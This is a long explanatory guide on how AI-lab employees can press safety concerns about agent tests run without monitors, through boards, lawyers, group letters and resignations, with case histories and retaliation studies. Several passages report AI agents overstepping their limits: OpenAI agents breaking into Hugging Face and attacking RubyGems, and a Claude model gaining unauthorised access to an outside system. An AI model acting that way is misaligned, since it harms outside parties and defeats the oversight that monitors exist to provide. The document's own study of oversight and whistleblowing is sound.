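A shareholder who accuses directors of ignoring a warning has to show that they received it. If the engineer mentions the monitors to a director over coffee, there may be no record of the warning.

Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect a company's records before they sue. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) therefore advises directors to document their oversight of safety in a form the company can produce. Since Delaware changed the law in 2025, shareholders can generally get only formal records, such as minutes and the papers a board received for its decisions. They are more likely to get a memo in the board's papers than a private message to one director.

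The record helps directors who respond to a concern. A court dismissed the case against McDonald's directors because the company's documents showed what they had done about the complaints. When offering the memo, the engineer can say, "The board may want to record that it looked at this." As with the research lead, it is better not to mention lawsuits.

### When a company lawyer has to pass a warning up

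Most American states, including California, have adopted some form of a professional rule that gives a company's lawyers a duty its engineers don't have. A lawyer must act on learning that someone in the company is violating the law, or a duty owed to the company, in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury. Unless the lawyer reasonably believes it is unnecessary, that means taking the matter to a higher authority in the company, and to the board if needed.

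Federal rules add a stricter duty for lawyers who represent listed companies before the SEC. A lawyer who finds credible evidence that someone has seriously breached securities law or a duty to the company must report it to the chief legal officer. If the response isn't adequate, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the whole board. These rules cover Anthropic, now a listed company, but probably not OpenAI.

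A lawyer who hears that two experts disagree about a sandbox has no such duty. The engineer has a better chance if they ask about something the company has stated, for example: "Our framework says we monitor high-risk agents. These tests don't have monitors. Is that consistent with what we've told the state and our investors?" If the answer is no, the lawyer has a legal problem and may have to take it upward. If the answer is yes, the engineer learns that the legal argument is weak before making it to a director.

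A conversation with a company lawyer may be confidential, but the confidentiality belongs to the company, which can reveal what the engineer said. This is another reason to consult an independent lawyer first.

### Companies with a public mission

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are *public benefit corporations*. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. A director therefore can't truthfully tell an employee who raises a safety concern that the law obliges the board to put profit first.

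The law gives the engineer no way to enforce this balance. Only shareholders can sue over it, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Courts also give directors a lot of freedom in how they strike the balance.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring places a stronger obligation on the commercial company's directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. In principle, an argument based on the company's interests is therefore the wrong one to lead with, though in practice directors who want the mission to succeed will also care about lawsuits and lost staff.

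Besides the board, engineers at Anthropic can try to persuade the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company. The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board, so it is more useful when the board persistently ignores safety than when it makes one bad decision.

These structures look strong on paper, but OpenAI's looked even stronger in 2023, when a nonprofit board controlled the whole company and had no duty to investors. The board removed the chief executive on a Friday and had agreed to reinstate him by the following Wednesday.

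### The removal of Sam Altman

Sutskever had considered replacing Sam Altman as chief executive for at least a year before November 2023. He testified that it hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. He had also talked about it for a long time with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

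Sutskever took his concerns to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and McCauley. They asked him for screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo in a disappearing e-mail because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

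On November 17 the board dismissed Altman, explaining only that he had not been consistently candid with it. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. Over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned on November 22, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

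The complaint was mainly about candour. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner testified to a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than a single cause. McCauley told the court that directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the removal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him.

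One part of the complaint did concern a safety procedure. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. If she is right, directors who relied on Altman could not have known whether OpenAI was following its own rules. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board can't accept a release without a safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of the facts was correct.

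Altman denied being dishonest and told the jury he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. The jury found on May 18, 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide who was right about 2023.

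Murati's testimony is the most useful for an employee looking for allies. She supplied much of the evidence against Altman but still wanted him to stay. In testimony quoted in Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*, she said her issues with him were "very much around management" and blamed the directors' handling of the dismissal for "complete and utter chaos". She had pressed them for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart. The directors seem to have found out too late that someone who confirms a problem has not agreed to any particular remedy.

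The attempt may also have left the board less able to deal with safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the ones they replaced.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, after an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, he shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI says the intruder reached only message channels open to the whole company.

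OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that after an internal investigation, the company accused both of leaking information, and that it was unclear what they had leaked.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the human resources department had formally warned him for sharing the memo with directors, and that OpenAI named the memo as a major reason when it dismissed him. He said the alleged leak was a planning document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after taking out anything sensitive. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal.

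Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. He was also an ally of Sutskever, who had just lost a fight with the chief executive, so office politics may have contributed. But by his own account he sent a document outside the company, which gave OpenAI a reason to dismiss him that was unrelated to the board. An employee who writes to directors is likely to get closer attention afterwards, which is a good reason to be stricter than colleagues about confidential material.

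The memo's title probably didn't help. It was memorable, but it also amounted to an accusation against everyone responsible for security.

### Years of security warnings

Other employees shared Aschenbrenner's worries. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) drew on five people familiar with the matter, who said the internal warnings began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees took their concerns to top executives and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

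According to the full story in The Indian Express, OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, so anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Much of its research documentation was on outside services, Slack and GitHub. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes didn't always go through security tests. The engineer has found a similar gap.

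OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". It keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and the shared store doesn't contain its models' weights. The company had acted on security before the summer of 2026, hiring Dane Stuckey as its new chief information security officer in October 2024. It now reviews its internal tools regularly.

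The largest reported shift came in August 2026, the month after the break-in at Hugging Face, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security. By then staff had been raising the subject for more than three and a half years. Even if the break-in prompted the move, the warnings may have influenced what those engineers fixed first, because a company in a hurry needs a list of known weaknesses and the employees who complained could have supplied one.

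The five people's accounts also don't establish which directors heard which warning, or whether the board ever discussed one at a meeting. A director who received a vague complaint in 2022 and got a reassuring answer from management may have thought the matter was settled. If the employees had asked the board to set a date for a follow-up report, the directors would at least have had to hear whether anything had changed.

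### What an ally on the board needs

A director who agrees with the engineer still has to convince the other directors, and the chief executive will probably be in the room or hear about the discussion soon afterwards. The 2023 crisis shows what can go wrong. It was one extreme case, though, and the same mistakes would do less damage when a director is asking for monitors rather than trying to remove someone.

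Directors need evidence they can show to other people. Sutskever's memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him. In it, he accused Altman of misreporting the opinion of Jason Kwon, another executive, about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. But Sutskever never asked Kwon, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. The memo named people the directors might want to interview, but as far as he knew, at least one of them had never been contacted. He testified that it hadn't occurred to him to check what Murati had told him, because he fully believed her. He has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". When employees and executives demanded reasons, the directors had a long file of private messages but no short explanation they were willing to publish.

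The engineer is in a stronger position because the logs exist and the safety team member has read them. A director can give two log files to the chief executive without revealing a private conversation or asking anyone to take a colleague's word.

A director also needs legal advice, preferably from a lawyer who doesn't work for the chief executive every day. An outside lawyer can tell the board what it has the power to order, what it must record and how much it can tell staff. Small requests rarely need this, but a director who wants to overrule the chief executive should get the advice first.

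Support among staff and investors matters more than the company's charter might suggest. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to cheer Altman's removal or to feel strongly either way. McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about "an evil coup". The directors had given those employees almost no evidence to weigh against that claim. Better evidence might not have been enough, though. Many of the people who signed the letter stood to lose a lot of money, because a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, depended on the company staying intact.

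Secrecy made this problem worse, but the directors had a reason for it, because Altman would have found out quickly if they had consulted 50 employees first. A director who only wants monitors connected doesn't need secrecy and can talk to the head of safety, the research lead and one or two investors before the meeting.

The board also needs a plan for what happens after its decision. In 2023, OpenAI's directors chose an interim chief executive who wanted her predecessor back. By that weekend, they were discussing a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea, and the talks quickly ended because of practical obstacles. He also recalled Toner telling executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That may have been a defensible reading of a nonprofit's charter, but it didn't help employees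 who wanted to know whether they would have a job on Monday. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

The engineer's request is much simpler to carry out. Someone has to connect the monitors, someone else has to tell the teams waiting for results, and the finance team needs a new release date if the old one slips. If the engineer's memo to the research lead already covers these steps, the director can use the same page.

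The engineer could also make a smaller request than a delay, by asking a director on the safety committee to send the chief executive one question: "Which agent tests in the past six months ran without monitors, and who approved them?" The director can do this in two minutes without a vote, and the question accuses nobody. The answer will probably arrive after Monday's tests have started but well before the release review, and the research lead will have to list those tests.

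## Acting as a group or resigning in protest

Suppose the larger tests in the invented example have run without monitors. The chief executive has answered the director's question with a list of nine unmonitored tests in six months. No agent has escaped as far as anyone knows, and the company plans another round next quarter. Several colleagues now share the engineer's worry. They could write to the company's leaders together, refuse the work together, or resign.

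### What numbers add

When many people raise a concern, leaders can't easily attribute it to one person's temperament. But on a technical question, the number of people who agree is weak evidence if they all rely on the same two logs. Three engineers who have each examined a different test collectively know more than 300 people who have read a summary.

A long list of names is better evidence of what staff think, and it also shows staff what their colleagues think. Gold reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed a staff letter in July 2026 because it would help establish "common knowledge". People have common knowledge of something when they all know it and know that the others know it too. A letter can therefore end the pluralistic ignorance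 that keeps worried colleagues quiet.

Signing together also protects each signer. A company can quietly move one engineer to a dull project, but it can't quietly move 500. The first few signers don't have this protection yet, so organisers may want to collect names privately and publish them all at once.

A group can also threaten to leave, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Their threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Few safety concerns will unite a whole company like that, and a smaller group's threat works only if the company badly needs its members.

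### Hirschman on leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how customers and members respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and complain, which he called *voice*. When people leave, leaders learn that something is wrong but rarely what it is. Critics who stay can explain the problem, but leaders may ignore them if they are sure the critics will never leave.

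Resignations can also weaken internal dissent, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its best critics. Hirschman thought loyalty could help, because loyal members put off leaving and try harder to change things. If an AI company's most worried researchers all resign, there may be less disagreement inside the company while its models become more dangerous.

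Hirschman also considered organisations whose harmful effects reach people who have left. A researcher who leaves an AI company over the risk of extinction still faces that risk, which is a reason to stay and argue. But Hirschman thought this reasoning could trap critics, because the worse the organisation becomes, the more they feel they must stay to prevent something even worse. He discussed US officials who doubted the Vietnam War but didn't resign, and whose colleagues learned to expect their objections and discount them.

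### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on organising at work, protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven non-union workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop.

The National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees for the company. Courts also exclude managers who shape company policy. A research lead is probably a supervisor, while a senior engineer who directs nobody may not be, whatever their title. So the most influential people who sign a group letter may have the least protection.

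The act often doesn't cover safety concerns because it protects joint action only when the action concerns the employees' interests as employees. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, denied protection to nursing-home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had complained for the patients' sake and not about their own working conditions. The board might also deny protection to employees who sign a letter about the harm an escaped AI agent could do to strangers. The signers could argue that a catastrophe would kill them too, but everyone else faces the same danger, so it may not count as a concern they have as employees.

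The engineer's group would have a stronger claim if it also raised concerns about working conditions, for example by asking that nobody lose a bonus for stopping a test. Employees who refuse one task but keep doing the rest of their job can lose protection they would have had in a full walkout. California's SB 53 covers some of the safety concerns that labour law leaves out, so the group should ask an independent lawyer about both laws before refusing any work.

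### Staff letters from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google employees learned that their company was working on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 of them, including dozens of senior engineers, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to pull Google out of the project and promise that it would never build technology for war. The letter later reached about 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen employees resigned.

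That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work. Gizmodo reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Executives may therefore have been responding to the bad publicity as much as to the moral argument.

The signers changed Google's decision but did much less to reduce the danger. The military continued Maven without Google. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* cites an estimate that the system now lets 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

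In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn" the public. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signers wanted companies to drop agreements that forbade criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and for no retaliation against people who went public after other routes had failed.

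No frontier AI company is known to have accepted everything the letter asked for. OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements the month before the letter, after a public scandal, so the signers deserve little credit for that. California later required large developers to provide anonymous reporting channels. The letter may have helped put the subject on lawmakers' agenda, but its influence on the law is hard to trace.

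Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter in early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over military uses of Claude. Their own companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers thought officials were playing the companies off against each other, and that this would work only while staff at each company didn't know where the others stood. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department, which it said kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The letter showed solidarity among employees at rival companies, but the employees didn't negotiate the contracts.

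*Pacing the Frontier* came out on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The published list of signers includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan put the total number of signers in September at more than 1,300.

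Even with a chief executive on the list, nearly a quarter of the first-day signers stayed anonymous. A copy of the list from that day, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In early August, the US government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models (NDTV, *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI*, 2026). But the letter had referred to "work already underway" to monitor releases, so the government might well have introduced the review even without the letter.

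| Letter | Request | Signers | Most senior signers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should leave a military project | About 4,000 | Senior engineers | Google let the contract end |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | AI companies should let staff warn the public | 13 | Current and former staff | No company is known to have accepted every request |
| Military AI, 2026 | Google and OpenAI should keep limits on military use | Hundreds | Unclear | OpenAI made its own agreement |
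| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | The US government should help develop ways to pace AI | More than 1,300 | Anthropic's chief executive | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |

### Why a chief executive signed

The only one of the four letters that drew a chief executive's support was also the only one addressed to a government. It placed little burden on Amodei's company, at least at first. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the signatories were not asking any company to slow down now. If governments later slowed AI development, the rules would presumably bind Anthropic's rivals too.

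The executives also hardly needed persuading. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* reports that Anthropic had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. The executives' signatures are therefore poor evidence that staff changed their leaders' minds.

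Low cost is only one possible explanation. Rivals who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, but US law generally lets them jointly ask the government for a rule. An executive who sincerely wanted to slow down might therefore choose to sign a letter to the government instead. The break-in had also just made the danger much easier to believe. And executives could hardly have signed the Maven letter, since it was addressed to them.

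A better test would be a request that the executive's own company give something up, whatever its rivals do. Amodei passed a mild version of that test in September, when he promised outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic without waiting for a law. Providing this access takes staff time and gives up some secrecy, but it is probably a far smaller sacrifice than postponing a model. Four letters on different subjects can't show much more than that executives readily sign requests that involve little sacrifice and may accept those that involve a moderate one.

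Organisers have to choose between attracting more signers and asking for more. thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that *Pacing the Frontier* came close to the strongest text that so many people would sign. The letter used the word "pacing" instead of "pause", asked only for preparation, and didn't spell out the worst dangers. That was sensible for a letter meant to show governments how widely staff shared the concern.

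The fourteen people in the engineer's group, who run the tests, could ask their company to put monitors on every agent test from next quarter, and the head of research would have to answer yes or no. If they softened the request to "we believe agent safety matters", they might get 400 signatures, including the head of research's, but the company might not add any monitors.

Letters also become less persuasive when people sign too many of them. The Irish Times reported that some AI workers joked they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Leaders can tell that a signature took 30 seconds, and that resigning is a much greater sacrifice.

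### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon left Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had joined from OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and had moved from training models to safety research only a week before he resigned, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

His Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his, two months later. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, but it doesn't prove his forecast right, since people can make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

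Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners. Anthropic therefore had no particular test to stop or safeguard to repair. A resignation over nine unmonitored tests would have given its leaders a much more specific problem, though it would probably have drawn less attention than his post, which had 115 million views by the next day.

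Colleagues spoke up within hours. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly backed Coxon's warning but added that the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

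Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August without explaining his decision at length. He later wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more, which is unusually direct evidence that one person's exit led another to speak.

Employees also urged their executives to pause development. In a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies, according to The Irish Times.

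Amodei's essay calling for slower development followed on September 12, and Altman backed it within hours. In an interview, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. But he described Coxon as criticising the whole industry's dynamic and not Anthropic, although Coxon had written that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly.

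### The resignation and the break-in

Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's post, but much of it had an earlier cause. Since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting to discuss what to do. Altman suggested in late July that the industry might have to slow down, and he wrote in September that the subject had dominated discussions at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

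Amodei's own account in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also starts before the resignation. He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. He also warned against treating the break-in as a one-off. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 but thought current systems provided much more evidence about their capabilities and failures.

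The week Coxon resigned would have been difficult for executives even without the resignation. Anthropic disclosed on September 9 that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system, the fourth such incident it had found. Two days later, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a store of shared software, in May. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) describes both disclosures.

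Coxon's resignation most likely affected when people spoke and how openly. Messages in Anthropic's staff group chat suggest that staff were already worried and that he made it easier to say so. He may also have led Amodei to publish his essay sooner or write it more bluntly. Drafts from before September 8 would help show whether he did, but none are public.

Changes in what the companies did are harder to find. The clearest is Anthropic's decision to let in outside evaluators, who will examine its safety practices, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. This commitment is worth more than a general promise of caution because outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps it and the evaluators can report what they find. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI but left the details for later.

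The promise to slow down is much vaguer. Altman's offer depended on rivals slowing too. OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, and Anthropic kept releasing new models after Amodei's essay. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. An outside check of those steps would be better evidence than the company's own account.

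Both companies paused some training while they investigated incidents. Nolan attributes those pauses partly to the growing concern that also produced the July letter, so staff may have contributed to the decisions to pause. There is no clear case from 2026 in which a resignation alone stopped a training run.

### Robinson, Bengio and the case for leaving

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October, after more than three years there, and gave different reasons from Coxon's. He had helped write the company's Preparedness Framework and knew its safety procedures well, but he thought new rules weren't enough. According to Financial Express, he objected to *iterative deployment*, in which a company releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. He thought this had become too dangerous because a sufficiently capable system might do irreparable harm the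 first time something went wrong.

Robinson asked AI companies to bring in safety expertise from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and, before building more capable models, to develop the science to ensure those models behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. That partly answers the second request but barely addresses the culture he was complaining about.

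A few days later, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*). He concedes that people inside have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns against motivated reasoning, the habit of believing whatever lets a person carry on, and says he fell into it himself.

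Researchers who leave their companies can go to LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Having this option makes his advice more practical, since researchers can resign without leaving the field. But he is also recruiting for his own organisation, though he doesn't appear to hide it.

### The case for staying

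Benton describes safety researchers' usual argument for staying, which is that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. They also feel that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton left anyway to join METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems.

Hubinger and Marks stayed at Anthropic and criticised the industry in public. They had up-to-date knowledge of the company's models, and journalists took their posts seriously partly because they still worked there. Hubinger also wrote that the company was trying its best. Employees who stay can tell leaders that a plan is inadequate and then help improve it, which is harder after leaving because former employees mostly have to guess what the plan is.

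The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff tries to give more power to employees who stay at their companies. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. According to The Irish Times, it began as a small side project to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin encouraged those who were staying to ask how to use their leverage. This approach is close to Hirschman's idea that voice needs a believable threat of exit. There is no public record yet of a company changing a decision because of the coalition.

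The strongest objection to Bengio's advice comes from the same theory. If only the employees who put safety first follow his advice, the companies will be left with those who don't. Bengio could reply that the employees who put safety first aren't slowing the race anyway, so the companies would lose less caution than it seems.

Whether it is better to resign or stay probably depends on the job. If someone like Coxon, who spent years making models more capable, stops that work, the company's progress slows a little, but if someone who runs safety tests leaves, the company may lose the person who would have found the next fault. Tests run by researchers who still worked at OpenAI led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But a safety researcher whose findings never change a release may mainly be making the company look more careful than it is.

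### What evidence would favour staying or leaving

The case for staying would be stronger if dated records showed insiders changing important decisions before an accident or scandal forced the company to act. Evidence that a company became less careful after its safety staff left, for instance by running fewer tests or responding to alarms more slowly, would also support staying. It would also help to know who replaced them. If the successors are just as careful, leaving does less damage than people fear, but it also puts less pressure on the company.

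The case for leaving would be stronger if a company repeatedly refused its safety staff's requests, especially if their work mostly helped products ship sooner. It would also be stronger if a company changed its practice after a resignation when no other recent event, such as a break-in, explained the change, or if former employees achieved more outside, for example by developing safeguards at METR or LawZero that companies then adopted.

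Some of this evidence may become public. If California's lawsuit against OpenAI goes ahead, executives' messages could come out, as they did in Musk's case. Evaluators with employee-like access could report whether safety teams get the computing power they ask for. That access could also affect whether researchers stay or resign, because a researcher who moves to an evaluator would lose access to much less information than one who leaves today.

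The engineer can't wait for all that, but can avoid Hirschman's trap by deciding in advance what would justify staying. The engineer might stay if monitors cover every agent test by the end of next quarter, and otherwise ask for a transfer or leave. Telling one trusted colleague about this makes it harder to keep postponing the deadline. If the engineer goes, it helps to give the head of research a specific reason, and to check beforehand that the safety team member knows where the logs are and is willing to keep asking for the monitors.

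## Retaliation and other ways advocacy backfires

By now the engineer in the invented example has argued with the research lead, filed a report, prompted a question from a director and organised fourteen colleagues. Each step has made it easier for the company to see who wants to slow the tests down. The company may respond with *retaliation*, which is harm done to an employee for raising a concern. Advocacy can also backfire when the company punishes nobody.

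### Five kinds of failure and their early signs

Retaliation may start with something much smaller than dismissal. An engineer who raises a concern might stop getting invitations to planning meetings, lose a project, or receive a poor review after several good ones. Each of these can have an innocent cause, so the engineer can ask colleagues who do similar work and raised no concern whether the same thing happened to them. If the whole team lost projects that month, the cause is probably the budget rather than retaliation.

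Allies can also withdraw. The safety team member who checked the logs may start to reply late, or ask the engineer not to name them in the next memo. They may be frightened or have begun to doubt the evidence. The engineer needs to ask which it is, because more logs will help only if they doubt the evidence.

A concern can also lose its credibility. This is already happening when people discuss the engineer's motives or an old mistake instead of the files. Sometimes the cause is only luck. The company has now run nine tests without monitors and knows of no escape, so the research lead can say that the engineer was wrong. But if each test had a 3 per cent chance of a serious escape, nine in a row would pass without one about 76 per cent of the time, and without monitors the company could have missed one. An engineer whose first memo called an escape unlikely but serious is now in a much better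 position than one who predicted disaster on Monday.

The company may also restrict what the engineer can see, for instance by moving the discussion to a channel they can't read or removing their access to the logs. Companies also tighten access for ordinary security reasons, especially after a leak. Either way, the engineer can no longer check whether the monitors work.

When advocacy backfires, the hardest effect to notice is that other people stop speaking up. Colleagues may stop asking awkward questions in meetings, or discuss the tests only by phone. The damage can outlast the original dispute, because the next person who finds strange files in a log may decide not to mention them.

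### What studies of whistleblowers found

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each. Organisations retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases (17 to 20 of the 30). The figure is a range because the sources were inconclusive in some cases. Whistleblowing harmed the person's career prospects in 43 to 57 per cent of cases, and four people received death threats.

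Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but by their last report more than 80 per cent had gone to someone outside. The retaliation figure includes many people who went much further than an internal memo, so the engineer can't use it to judge how risky the memo was.

AIWI has collected six cases of named insiders at AI and other technology companies. All six tried internal channels first and later went outside. AIWI found some change at the company in every case, but it counts small changes. For example, Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and Microsoft updated some safety features but never withdrew the product. AIWI worked from public sources and didn't ask the companies for their side. It also chose the six cases for publication from more than 70 it had reviewed, so it is unsurprising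 that none of them ended without any change.

The personal results were mixed. Three of the six founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, one still works for the company they criticised, and one can't find a job.

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), a broader study by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They concluded that retaliation might be best predicted from the context, such as the support a whistleblower has at work, rather than from the whistleblower's personal characteristics. This gives the engineer another reason to find allies early. It doesn't prove that allies prevent retaliation, since colleagues may also avoid someone the company is already punishing.

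### Why famous cases can't give the risk

Famous cases can make retaliation look more common than it is. If 1,000 employees raise a concern and their companies punish 20 of them, the retaliation rate is 2 per cent. Journalists might hear about 10 of those 20, because a dismissal is news and a person who has lost a job has less reason to keep quiet, but about only 7 of the other 980. Retaliation would then appear in 10 of the 17 famous cases, or 59 per cent.

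Now suppose that the companies punish 200 of the 1,000. Journalists hear about 100 of those 200, and about 70 of the other 800. Retaliation again appears in 59 per cent of the famous cases, although the real rate is ten times what it was before. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the retaliation rate among famous cases is compatible with almost any risk for an ordinary report. Estimating the real risk would require knowing how often each kind of case becomes public, which nobody knows.

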